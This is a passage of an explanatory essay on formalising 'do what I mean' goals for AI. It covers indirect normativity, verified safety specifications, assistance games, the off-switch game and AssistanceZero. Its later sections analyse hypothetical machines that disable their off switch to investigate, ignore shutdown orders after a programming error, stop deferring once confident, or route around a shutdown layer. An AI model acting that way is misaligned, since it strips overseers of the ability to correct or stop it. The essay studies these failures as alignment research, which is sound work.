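### The test of unlimited computing power

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has long tested whether people understand a problem by asking if they could write a program to solve it with unlimited computing power. For chess, they could write a program that lists every legal move, every reply to each move and so on until every possible game has ended, then works backwards to find the move with the best guaranteed result. No real computer could finish the calculation, but anyone who can write this program knows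 exactly what perfect play is and only has to find a way to approximate it with less computation.

Nate Soares (2015), in *MIRI's Approach*, contrasts this with a task that sounds simple. A computer the size of Jupiter controls factories and laboratories, and its goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms, and the machine may take apart anything to get the carbon. Soares wrote that nobody knew how to program the computer to do this. It would be fast enough for any calculation, but its programmers could not write down the calculation they wanted.

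Part of the difficulty is connecting the word "carbon" to whatever model of the world the machine develops. Suppose its programmers define diamond using a model in which atoms are the basic objects. The machine then learns that atoms consist of smaller particles, and its new model may contain nothing labelled "carbon atom". The programmers would easily recognise carbon in the new model, but they would have to give the machine a rule for doing so. Soares calls this problem ontology identification in *The Value Learning Problem* (2016).

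The same paper considers machines that learn what to value from labelled examples. Such a machine has to notice when its examples leave a question open. If every file the team deleted was both old and unneeded, the examples don't show whether age or lack of need made deletion acceptable. A good learner would notice this and ask.

The idealised program for the server considers every possible set of deletions, then must rank the results by how well they fit what the user meant. More computing power does not help anyone write that ranking step. The procedures in the previous section rank results by the user's predicted reaction instead, so the difficulty becomes defining "user" and "reaction".

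People who fail the test don't understand the problem, but they may still be able to build something that handles it. Nobody can write out an exact definition of a cat, yet trained programs recognise cats in photographs very well. MIRI's case for the test depends on the stakes. If a program mislabels a cat, someone can correct it, but people might not get the chance to correct a powerful machine with a slightly wrong goal. MIRI also wouldn't rely on a definition of values alone. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* treats value specification as one part of a research programme that also covers highly reliable agents and designs that tolerate error.

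### Formalising the operator and their reflection

In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano notes that formally defining his own procedure would require formal definitions of "the operator" (the overseer) and "upon reflection".

A formal definition has to pick out the operator and nothing else, but in a machine's model of the world the operator is a pattern in a huge amount of data. Christiano thinks picking out that pattern amounts to understanding how learning works, especially how a system learns language or learns without labelled examples. He connects it to several of MIRI's problems, including ontology identification. Reflection seems to him a tricky philosophical problem. It requires a rule for working out what an error-prone physical system "really wants", or what it would do without the errors.

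He had already attempted both definitions. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, took up an approach that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had named. Instead of listing what is valuable, a designer specifies an AI system's values by reference to what someone would value under ideal conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the idea as a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible world *w*:

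U(*w*) = how good I would judge *w* to be after an idealised process of reflection

The 2012 proposal replaces the informal words in that line with mathematical objects. It has four steps:

1. Take detailed measurements of a particular person's brain. Define H as the mathematical model that an exhaustive search would find to explain those measurements.
2. Define T as an ideal computer with unlimited power. A standard mathematical model of a computer would do, as would an exact specification of the programming language Python running with unlimited memory.
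3. Consider what would happen if H could use T for as long as they liked. They could make themselves a pleasant place to work, create colleagues, simulate worlds like Earth and study what is worth wanting.
4. Let U be the number this process finally produces. The AI system acts so as to make that number as high as possible.

The result of a fixed calculation can still depend on what the AI system decides to do, because the people inside the calculation can simulate the system and watch how it reasons before they settle on a number. They can use that number to reward the behaviour they want, including the system replacing itself with a better design.

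Nobody has to run the calculation. The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares it to defining *n* as the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰. That definition identifies exactly one number, and people can prove things about *n* even though no one could count that far. Christiano hoped that an AI system could similarly form sound beliefs about U. If people can work out that H would hate torture, a system that reasons at least as well as they do should work it out too.

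The definition depends on several assumptions, including that the search in step 1 finds the person. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) had explained how it might not. Attempts to define a person mathematically often look for the shortest program that reproduces the person's behaviour. If the whole universe is deterministic and has a short description, that description may be the shortest program. It would reproduce the behaviour perfectly but reveal nothing about the person in particular.

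The proposal also assumes that the person's judgement survives the process. Someone alone with an infinitely powerful computer might put off the work forever, or create a companion and gradually lose interest in the outside world. Early choices about their surroundings could change their character and so every later choice. In the discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation*, the post announcing the proposal, Christiano expected a pleasant environment and a community of colleagues to help. He also raised the problem that the person would soon realise they were hypothetical, and might then care more about hypothetical people than before. Another participant pointed out that a selfish person might tell the AI system to serve the simulated people instead of the living ones.

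If the person accidentally used the computer to start a calculation that never ends, U would be undefined. Christiano could stop any program that runs for more than a million years, but he ultimately wanted the person to be able to run calculations of any length, and no complete safeguard would allow that.

The most revealing objection is that an AI system might not be able to use the definition at all. Suppose we replace the brain measurements with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to compute from the data but practically impossible to reverse. An unlimited search could recover the data from the hash, so the new definition still picks out the same person and the same U. But a real system could not work out from the hash that this person dislikes torture. A definition can therefore be exact and still give the system that must follow it almost no usable information. Christiano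 replied that the system could borrow people's models of each other, or ask them. The objector then wondered what it could ask, since people don't know how to formalise "torture" either.

A later version of the definition responds to this difficulty by building the utility function from predictions that a capable system should be able to make, such as how people very similar to those alive today would judge the futures open to them. This version relies less on an imaginary person with an infinite computer, but some of the people whose judgments it uses may live in improbable futures that the system predicts badly.

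Christiano said the 2012 definition was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if pursued without restrictions, a standard he called "not terrible". He never recommended running a machine on it, but he also valued it because people could criticise it exactly. The hash objection, for example, attacks one particular step, and anyone can check whether the objection holds. "Infer what the user probably meant" is much harder to criticise so exactly, because a defender can always reply that the user would not have meant that. Allowing exact criticism may be the best argument for formalising DWIM, even for someone who expects every current attempt to fail.

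*New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* describes a different, more direct attempt to read a person's values from their brain. The method assumes unlimited computing power and a complete low-level model of the world's causes and effects. It searches for the decision algorithm that best describes a given brain. Translating a brain state into a decision state and then following the algorithm must give the same result as letting the brain act and then translating what it did. Among algorithms that pass this test, the method favours those that compress the brain's behaviour well, have coherent beliefs, choose sensible means to their ends and explain as much as possible.

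This supplies a construction as well as a definition, which critics of talk about "the human utility function" had long demanded. But it relies on strong assumptions about what values are. In the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, one participant preferred Christiano's design because it takes fewer positions on the nature of ethics. A search for sensible, coherent algorithms may also make the brain look better than it is, since real people are often neither sensible nor coherent.

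Christiano himself came to think that approval requires much less formal work than a utility function. Judging an action requires knowing only what the AI system knows, while judging a whole future might require becoming far wiser than any living person. In his example, a system must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. An overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it, using at least the system's evidence and thinking for at least as long.

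He prefers to obtain those judgements through supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled. People could then do the reflection themselves, perhaps over a week and with help from AI assistants, so nobody would have to define it for an imaginary person. He acknowledges that it is a big open question whether such limited reflection can inform people well enough to evaluate the system's decisions. An overseer who needs to know everything the system knows might need more than a week if the decision is hard enough.

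### Specifications that a machine can check

A less ambitious approach would formalise limits on what a system may do instead of everything a person means. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe a family of designs with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
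- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The proof can show that the chance of a forbidden outcome stays below a stated limit, rather than that the outcome is impossible. Either guarantee is relative to the world model, so if the model is wrong, what happens may differ greatly from what was proved.

A formal specification can be cautious. It might guarantee that certain terrible outcomes stay rare and that everyone keeps at least the resources for their previous standard of living, without trying to describe an ideal world. Laws are a partial precedent, because they define some clearly bad acts fairly precisely and leave most of life unregulated. But laws rely on judges to interpret them in unexpected cases, whereas a verifier can only apply the specification as written.

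A team can write the earlier requirements for the server in this form, and add a fourth so that the system does not archive a dataset that a colleague's job is about to read. Let P be the folder in which the system may work. A plan is acceptable if:

1. free space on the server at 23:00 ≥ 200 GB;
2. for every file *f* outside P, contents after(*f*) = contents before(*f*);
3. for every file *f* removed from P, the archive disk holds a copy *c* with contents(*c*) = contents(*f*);
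4. no running or scheduled job needs a removed file before 08:00.

A program could check all four before the system touched anything, given a correct model of the disks and the schedule.

Suppose the nightly backup is also stored on the archive disk. The system moves 210 gigabytes of old results there, checks every copy and leaves the server with plenty of room. The archive disk is now nearly full, so the backup fails. The plan meets all four conditions but defeats the purpose of the request, because none of the conditions requires the backup to succeed. The need for a successful backup was so obvious to the user that they mentioned the backup only as a deadline.

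The team can add a fifth condition, that tonight's backup must finish. The verifier then needs a world model that includes where the backup goes and how large it will be. If the model treats the archive disk as unlimited, the verifier will prove that the backup finishes, but the backup will fail anyway. Correcting the model leaves other gaps. For example, if the whole company can access the archive disk, the system could expose confidential interviews while preserving all of them. A sixth condition could forbid that. Each addition improves the specification, but the team has to think of it first or have some way to find out what is missing.

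Researchers who study programming tools have worked on intent formalization, which turns an informal request for code into conditions that a machine can check. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that "removes duplicates" from a list. Given 1, 2, 2, 3, the function could return 1, 2, 3 or 1, 3. Both readings are reasonable, and one example is enough to show which the programmer had in mind.

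In *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, Shuvendu Lahiri, Sarah Fakhoury and colleagues (2022) built a tool that uses examples of inputs and outputs to clarify what a user wants. A language model generates several candidate programs, along with tests that state what the function should return for a given input. The tool shows the user a test that would separate the candidates, and the user says whether it matches what they want. The tool discards programs inconsistent with the answer. On a collection of short Python problems, the first suggested program was correct for about 48% of problems without any questions, about 70% after one question, and about 85% after up to five.

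This is good evidence that asking a few exact questions can recover much of what a short request leaves out. But the setting was favourable. The researchers simulated the user with the correct solution to each problem, so every answer was right, and the tasks were small functions that affected nothing outside the program. On the server, a similar tool would have to identify the possibility that the archive disk would be too full for the backup before it could ask whether the plan was still acceptable in that case.

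Checkable conditions can also be true and nearly useless. "The function returns a list" holds for a correct program that removes duplicates and for countless wrong ones. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2024), Madeline Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues therefore judged conditions written by language models both by whether they were true of correct code and by how well they ruled out incorrect code. Some were strong enough to catch real bugs, including 64 historical ones from open-source software. The first four conditions for the server do poorly by the second standard because they don't rule out a plan that any member of the team would reject.

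### Proof, meaning and time

A proof that a system meets its specification does not show whether the specification expresses what anyone wanted. Even specialists working on a very small problem can disagree about that.

One such problem is how to build an agent that lets people press its shutdown button but doesn't try to get the button pressed. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (johnswentworth, 2024) suggests an agent made of two parts, each with a veto over the whole agent's actions. One part plans as though nobody will press the button, and the other as though somebody will. Neither has a reason to interfere with the button, because each acts as though the outcome were already settled. The design is meant to produce an agent that responds to the button, does not manipulate it, and gives the same properties to any agent it creates.

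Readers objected that the agent would have to act on beliefs it had reason to think false. It would bet as though the button had no connection with the person about to press it, so a better-informed opponent could win money from it. One reader thought the original problem required an agent without this flaw. If so, the design solves a different problem, and the mathematics doesn't settle which list of requirements is right.

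The discussion of *A shutdown problem proposal* also covered an earlier solution, which Koen Holtman had published in 2019 with proofs and a computer simulation. After about an hour with the paper, johnswentworth suspected that the agent would create successors that resist shutdown, although he had not found an error in the proof. A defender answered that the agent in the simulation declined to create such successors. johnswentworth complained that the extra formalism "mostly makes it easier for problems to go unnoticed". His suspicion is weak evidence against Holtman's result, but the exchange does suggest that formal work isn't automatically easier to inspect. Formalism helps only when readers can trace each formal statement back to the plain requirement behind it.

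Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, compares instructions for AI systems to contracts, because neither can cover every situation in advance. Nay proposes that designers use legal standards, which communicate vague and incomplete goals. A fiduciary duty, for instance, obliges a person to act in someone else's interests without listing the acts this requires. An advocate of formal specification could answer that standards work because courts and other people share an understanding of them, and critics doubt that a machine would share it in an unfamiliar situation. Nay's comparison is more persuasive for office work, where situations are mostly familiar, than for a system that discovers new physics.

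The other common reply is that a formal theory may arrive too late. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd describes instruction-following as the main target developers already use, and expects this to continue until the first AGIs if current trends hold. Even a perfect definition would not help with those systems if it came after them. Christiano felt a similar pressure in 2012 and wanted to leave the hard philosophy to a hypothetical person with more time, so that living people could concentrate on avoiding catastrophe.

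A rough definition does not become safer when time is short, and the critics could take the lack of time as a reason to give powerful systems fewer and simpler commands. A team can also formalise some rules without waiting for a theory of meaning. For example, it can now set file permissions that stop the system from changing a colleague's folder. If the server enforces them properly, they will protect the folder even when the system has misunderstood the request.

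## Assistance games as a middle position

A formal definition of DWIM can describe the relation between person and machine exactly and leave the person's wishes as an unknown for the machine to learn. People can then prove things about the definition, as its critics demand, even though nobody has written down how much a dataset matters to the team.

### A reward that only the person knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard version, which researchers now call an assistance game. It has two players, a person and a machine, and these parts:

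- the states *s* that the world can be in;
- the actions *h* open to the person and the actions *m* open to the machine;
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a hidden parameter θ, which stands for what the person wants;
- a reward function *r*(*s*, *h*, *m*; θ), a rule that gives a number for how good each combination of state and actions is for a person with that θ;
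- starting probabilities for the first state and for θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Chance picks the first state and θ. The person sees θ but the machine does not. In each round both players see the state, choose an action and see what the other did. They then receive the same reward, so the machine does well only if the person does. The best pair of strategies maximises the expected total:

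E[ Σ γᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *m*ₜ; θ) ]

On the server, θ could record how much each file matters to the user. The user's actions include typing the request, moving a folder and telling the system to stop. Each of them is evidence about θ, which the machine can weigh with Bayes' rule:

P(θ | *h*) is proportional to P(*h* | θ) × P(θ)

Suppose the machine assigns a 50% probability that the user cares only about free space and a 50% probability that the user also wants to keep old results. It then observes the user moving a small results folder to the archive disk instead of deleting it. If it estimates that 90% of users who want to keep results would do this, and 30% of those who don't, its probability that this user wants to keep them rises to 75%.

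An older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, also infers a reward function from behaviour, by assuming that the person is acting well and working out what reward would explain their actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that one fault in using this alone is that a machine that adopted the reward function of a person making coffee in the morning would try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the machine always aims at reward for the person, and only its estimate of that reward changes.

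The other fault is that the best actions for a person working alone may not best teach the machine what they want. In one of their examples, θ is the value of a paperclip to the person and 1 − θ is the value of a staple. The person makes two items, and then the machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Working alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. If the machine treats this as expert behaviour and starts with all values of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely, it can conclude only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person had made one of each, the machine would have inferred that they had no preference and made 50 of each, worth 50. The person would have given up 0.02 in the first step and gained 4.1 in the second.

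A person who understands the game will therefore sometimes act oddly to inform the machine, and the machine should expect this. Finding the best strategies for both players is difficult, but easier than in most games with private information because θ is the only thing the players do not share. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the person be rational. In their larger games too, the person's best strategy involved teaching, and the machine interpreted it as teaching.

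### Russell's three principles

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the 2016 work, proposes assistance games as a new foundation for AI. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, restates three principles from his book *Human Compatible* (2019):

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
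3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

He contrasts these with the "standard model", in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. The second principle, that the machine is uncertain about the objective, is the unusual one. If the person might still supply evidence about the objective, the machine has a reason to wait for it, ask for it or avoid destroying the chance of getting it. Uncertainty makes no difference to a machine that can never learn more, because it can average the possibilities and pursue the average as a fixed goal.

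Russell lists several results for such machines, each with conditions. If the machine's starting beliefs about human rewards meet certain assumptions, it will on average do the person no harm. It will generally avoid changing things whose value it does not know, so a system on the server would leave an unfamiliar folder alone. Even a machine that knows nothing about the person's preferences can help by expanding what the person can do.

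### The off-switch game

Russell also claims that an uncertain machine has an incentive to let people switch it off. The argument is in Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a version of the assistance game with a single decision. The machine has a plan whose value to the person is U, but it does not know U. It has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person, which is worth E[U] on average.
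- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the plan and wait, which lets the person either allow the plan or switch the machine off.

A rational person who knows U allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U if U is positive and 0 otherwise, or max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold on average:

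E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

So deferring to a rational person is at least as good as either acting or stopping. It is strictly better than both if the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

Suppose the plan is to delete a large folder from the server. There is an 80% chance that this is worth +10 to the team, and a 20% chance that it destroys something they need and is worth −30. Then:

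- acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2;
- switching off is worth 0;
- deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The machine gains 6 by deferring, which is the expected loss that the user's refusal prevents. This gives a reason for the checks in procedures such as DWIMAC. Asking raises the machine's expected payoff, so it would ask even without a rule requiring it to. The game doesn't account for the user's time, but asking would still be worthwhile here if it reduced the payoff by 5.

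People make mistakes, however. If the user makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, they sometimes block a good plan and sometimes allow a bad one. Deferring is then worth:

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 30 × *e* = 8 − 14*e*

Deferring is better than acting only if 8 − 14*e* is greater than 2, which means the user's error rate must be below 3/7, or about 43%. The limit is this high because the machine is so unsure. If it became 99% sure that deletion was worth +10, acting would be worth 9.6 and deferring 9.9 − 10.2*e*, so it should defer only if the user erred less than about 3% of the time.

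Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a less uniform kind of error. Their person allows a plan with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. Such a person errs most often when little is at stake. With β set to 10, the user would wrongly block the good deletion 27% of the time but allow the bad one only about 5% of the time, and deferring would be worth about 5.6. If the machine's uncertainty about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is:

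σ² × (how sharply approval rises with U, on average) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess)

The first term depends on the person's approval tracking the plan's value. If the switch went off at random, as in a thunderstorm, that term would be zero and the machine would have no reason to preserve the switch. If the machine is certain of U, σ² is zero, so it defers only to a person who never errs. The same work gives the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. Showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because only the car knows what it should do.

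People disagree about whether a machine should ever have this discretion. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that people may want different shutdown behaviour in different circumstances, and requires only that a machine not try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances. A designer could leave the toddler's case out of those circumstances. In an assistance game, the machine instead decides using its estimates of U and of the person's reliability.

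Making a machine very uncertain does not solve this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty gives it more incentive to defer but makes it less useful, and its usefulness falls faster when it has more plans to choose from. For example, a system that asked about every temporary file would be easy to stop but barely useful.

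### Treating a written objective as evidence

The Outcome Pump fails because it treats its user's formula as a complete description of what the user wants. In an assistance game, writing a formula is one more human action, from which the machine can infer what the writer probably had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a method.

"Inverse Reward Design" describes an engineer who designs a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it where there is only grass and dirt, so she never thinks to penalise lava. A robot that follows her reward literally may later drive straight through lava. Under the paper's method, the robot considers the setting for which she wrote the reward. A reward that also penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in her tests, so the reward she wrote is not evidence about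 whether she wants the robot to avoid lava.

The formal assumption is that a designer tends to choose a written reward *w* that leads to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true reward *w\**:

P(*w* | *w\**) is proportional to exp(β × average true value of the behaviour that *w* produces in training)

Here a higher β means a better designer, which is the opposite of its sense in the off-switch game. The machine uses Bayes' rule to get a probability for each possible true reward. It then samples from these rewards and chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across the sample. The caution has to come from this last step, since a machine that maximised the average reward would ignore how widely the possible rewards differ.

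Suppose a programmer writes "maximise free bytes" after testing a system on a server where every file had a backup. "Maximise free bytes without deleting the only copy of anything" would have produced the same behaviour in those tests. When the system finds a file without a backup, it treats both objectives as possible readings of what the programmer meant and leaves the file alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world and counted the runs in which the robot touched lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of each test map was lava. The robot reliably avoided lava when it was given an indicator for each type of terrain. It also did well when it had only raw sensor readings and the designer had forgotten that lava might exist. It did worse when the designer based the reward on the labels from a classifier that sorted each square into dirt,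 grass or target. The robot then had to infer both a reward on the raw readings that matched the intended behaviour and how uncertain to be about it.

The robot's caution makes it avoid any unfamiliar square, even one with a pot of gold on it. The designers expected follow-up questions to the engineer to help. More seriously, the method works only if the machine's set of possible rewards includes something close to the true one. For example, if the robot describes terrain by amounts of red, green and blue, and a reward can only be a weighted sum of the three, there may be no reward in the set that penalises lava without also penalising harmless ground.

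### Is a hidden objective enough?

Inverse reward design led AI safety researcher Rohin Shah to suggest a general definition in 2018. A "do what we mean" system optimises a latent variable, which it cannot observe directly, while a "do what we say" system optimises something that someone has specified explicitly. By this definition, the Outcome Pump is a "do what we say" system, and a machine in an assistance game is a "do what we mean" system. Shah did not require a probability distribution over the latent variable. He also counted as "do what we mean" a system whose objective is implicit in how a person acts and never becomes fully certain.

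Shah later called the definition flawed. Many machines have to optimise something they cannot observe, and often it has nothing to do with anyone's intentions. A program that drills for the largest underground oil deposit has a hidden target, but it would drill under a school if the oil was there. What such a machine pursues depends on how the hidden variable is connected to its observations. Shah thought Russell's three principles came closer. The third supplies this connection by making human behaviour the evidence, but it does not specify what a given behaviour is evidence for.

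### When the machine has learned all it can

This gap is the basis of an objection that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI call fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Its designers meant it to learn what people want, but the colour is the only human preference that matters to its goal. When they try to switch it off, they argue that its own goal gives it reason to defer to people, who know the colour better than it does. The machine asks for their favourite colour, and once they answer "red", it no longer has any reason to stop.

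The off-switch game does not rule this out. Its proof compares acting at once, stopping and deferring, but a capable machine might also disable the switch, investigate, and then decide. In the server example, a free and accurate investigation would be worth 8, the same as deferring to a perfect user. If the user erred 10% of the time, deferring would be worth only 6.6, so by its own estimate the machine would do better to disable the switch and investigate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their conclusion, noting that the person's decision is their model's only source of information.

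This may be harmless if the machine is learning the right reward, but it is dangerous if the true reward is not among the candidates the machine considers. Suppose a server system considers only two possibilities: the user wants free space, or the user wants free space and no lost files. The user also wants to keep some interviews confidential. The system proposes to archive them on a disk that the whole company can read, and the user objects. Neither candidate explains the objection well. The first might give it a probability of 0.1% and the second 1%. Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with each other, so if they started equally likely, one objection raises the second to 91% and three independent objections raise it to 99.9%. The system is now almost certain of a reward that puts no value on confidentiality, so it will treat further objections as the user's mistakes and have no reason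 to defer to them.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) showed how one programming error can have the same result. In his game, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the machine value the −50 outcome at +54. That machine takes the risky action whatever the person recommends, and it ignores an order to shut down because it values continuing more than stopping. The −50 outcome therefore happens in 5% of games and lowers the average score by 2.5 per game, which is more than the best outcome is worth.

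Critics at MIRI also say that nobody knows how to make an AI system play an assistance game. According to *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, Russell first replies that this is true only of systems based on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. He then answers the complaint that learning preferences just replaces the problem of specifying wishes with the problem of specifying how to learn them. He compares this to dismissing a square-root algorithm because it does not contain the root of a particular trillion-digit number. A rule for finding an answer can be far easier to write than the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences would almost certainly be simpler than a full description of them, but he denied that this makes a machine with a wrong rule any easier to switch off.

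Russell also maintained that the machine would let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original proof. Its beliefs start out weak and converge gradually, so it could learn from the person's decision for a long time. Other defenders accept that the deference eventually ends. On their view, a machine that has correctly worked out what people want will serve them at least as well without interruption, and continuing to defer would require it to ignore what it has learned.

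Both sides can agree on the mathematics but differ over whether people can write a learning rule that gives the right answer after unlimited evidence. If people can, nobody will need the off switch by the time the machine stops letting people turn it off. Yudkowsky expects people to get the rule wrong and wants an off switch for that case. An assistance game offers little protection against such an error, because the machine's incentive to defer depends on the same beliefs that contain the error.

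In the 2018 note, Shah suggested adding a separate "do what we say" layer to a "do what we mean" core. The core would usually produce good behaviour, and the layer would make the machine shut down on request even if the core treated the request as certainly a mistake. Carey had already analysed a simple version of this arrangement. When he made the machine obey shutdown orders automatically, the person could order the safe action, then order a shutdown if the machine disobeyed, and average 0.9 per game. But the faulty machine took a route on which the shutdown order was unavailable whenever it could, and the game became a losing one again. A large reward for shutting down didn't help, because it led the correct machine to shut down too.

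The extra layer is still worth having because it depends on one small piece of software that people can verify, while the core needs correct beliefs about everything that matters to people. But the layer has to block every route around it, and a capable machine may find routes that its designers missed. Even without the layer, a machine in an assistance game can be safe to shut down under some conditions. *Human Control* (2023) proves this for one set of four conditions, which include the machine knowing what the person has observed and the person never requesting an unnecessary shutdown.

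### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved only small assistance games, with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and the assistant build a house together in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Only the person can see the blueprint. Both players gain a point each time either one places or removes a block correctly, and both lose a point each time either one does so incorrectly.

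A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. One neural network estimates which block belongs at each position, what the person will do next, how good the situation is and which action looks promising. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves. In simulation, AssistanceZero built 27% of each house, while the best version of PPO built about 7%. AssistanceZero also reduced the person's block actions from about 200 to 158.

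These results came from tests with a simulated person, so Laidlaw and colleagues also compared eight ways of simulating one. They recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions. Models built on the assumption that people act almost optimally predicted their moves very badly and finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, whereas real people finished 25%. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted single moves best, but their small errors accumulated, and they built more slowly than people did. A hybrid model planned ahead while staying close to recorded behaviour. It finished 26% of a house in three minutes and 91% in twenty, compared with 25% and 95% for people, and training with it produced the best assistants.

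With the hybrid as partner, the assistant saved about 65 of the 245 actions that the simulated person needed alone. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper saved about four. In a study with real players, each participant built the same house with several kinds of help and rated each kind out of 5. The AssistanceZero assistant scored 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. Players were impressed that when they broke one or two misplaced blocks, the AssistanceZero assistant removed others that were wrong for the same reason.

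This is good evidence that a machine can infer a complicated goal from ordinary actions and corrections, and that the game is no longer just theoretical. It doesn't test fully updated deference, because every possible goal was a grid of blocks and the true one was always among the candidates. Mistakes were also easy to fix, since a player could break a wrong block in one move.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in the same way. Chat messages would be the actions and a written task would be the hidden goal. One model would play the user and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and less reason to fool the user than under current training, which often rewards answers that people rate highly. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) uses a related approach, in which a language model follows a simulated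 student's reasoning and decides whether, when and how to step in. It compares how existing models and human teachers intervene, but does not train an assistant to infer a hidden goal.

### What the model of the person assumes

AssistanceZero succeeded with a good model of the person and a goal that researchers could write as a grid. In less tidy settings, the terms that the operational procedures leave undefined become parts of the game that the designer has to specify.

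| Term in the procedures | What the designer of an assistance game must supply |
|---|---|
| What counts as an "objection" | The probability that the person protests or presses the switch, for each possible θ |
| Whether Hugh has "understood the situation" | What the person observes and knows when they act |
| "What I mean" | The probability that someone with a given θ would use these words |
| The size of a consequence | The reward function and the set of possible values of θ |
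| Who the user or principal is | Which person in the world is the player, and which events count as their actions |

Most of these entries belong to P(*h* | θ), the probability that a person who wants θ would do *h*. In the earlier example, the user moved a results folder to the archive disk, and the system's probability that they wanted to keep old results rose to 75%. It rose because the system assumed that people who want to keep results archive them more often. If the system had assumed that everybody archives out of habit, the probability would not have changed. If it had assumed that people archive what they have stopped caring about and leave valued results where they are, the probability would have fallen. The formula for updating is equally exact in all three cases. The system cannot tell which assumption is right just by watching the user, because different combinations of wishes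 and habits can produce the same behaviour.

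## Whether a user can be modelled accurately enough

A procedure that uses predicted reactions seems to need less than an assistance game, because it only has to predict what the user would say. In 2015 Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about how accurate that prediction would have to be.

### Replacing the user with a prediction

Bostrom uses "genie" for an AI system that carries out orders of limited scope and can question its user along the way. Arbital's page on such systems adds that the system must first recognise the situation as ambiguous before it can ask. Christiano then described a "pseudo-genie". Whenever the genie would consult a person or give them a chance to step in, the pseudo-genie does so only with some small probability. Otherwise it predicts what the person would have said and carries on as though they had said it. If the genie on the server asked before removing each large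 folder, the pseudo-genie might ask about one folder in twenty and predict the user's answer for the rest.

Christiano wanted to model the user because people have limited time. A genie needs a person to make every medium- or long-term decision. To decide well, that person may rely on other AI systems that also need people to make their decisions, so the demand for human effort can grow exponentially.

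He made two claims about the pseudo-genie. The weaker one is that it will fail catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or the original genie would have failed too. The stronger one is that, if the user behaves sensibly, an inaccurate prediction will cause such a failure only if it is obviously and badly wrong. He set aside the possibility that the system comes to believe it is in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the user, and predicts accordingly.

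Yudkowsky (2015) largely accepted the weaker claim but did not expect most systems of this kind to predict people reliably when it mattered most. One difficulty is that the real user has no memory of the predicted conversations. Someone who has answered 99 questions may answer the hundredth differently from someone who has seen none of the earlier ones.

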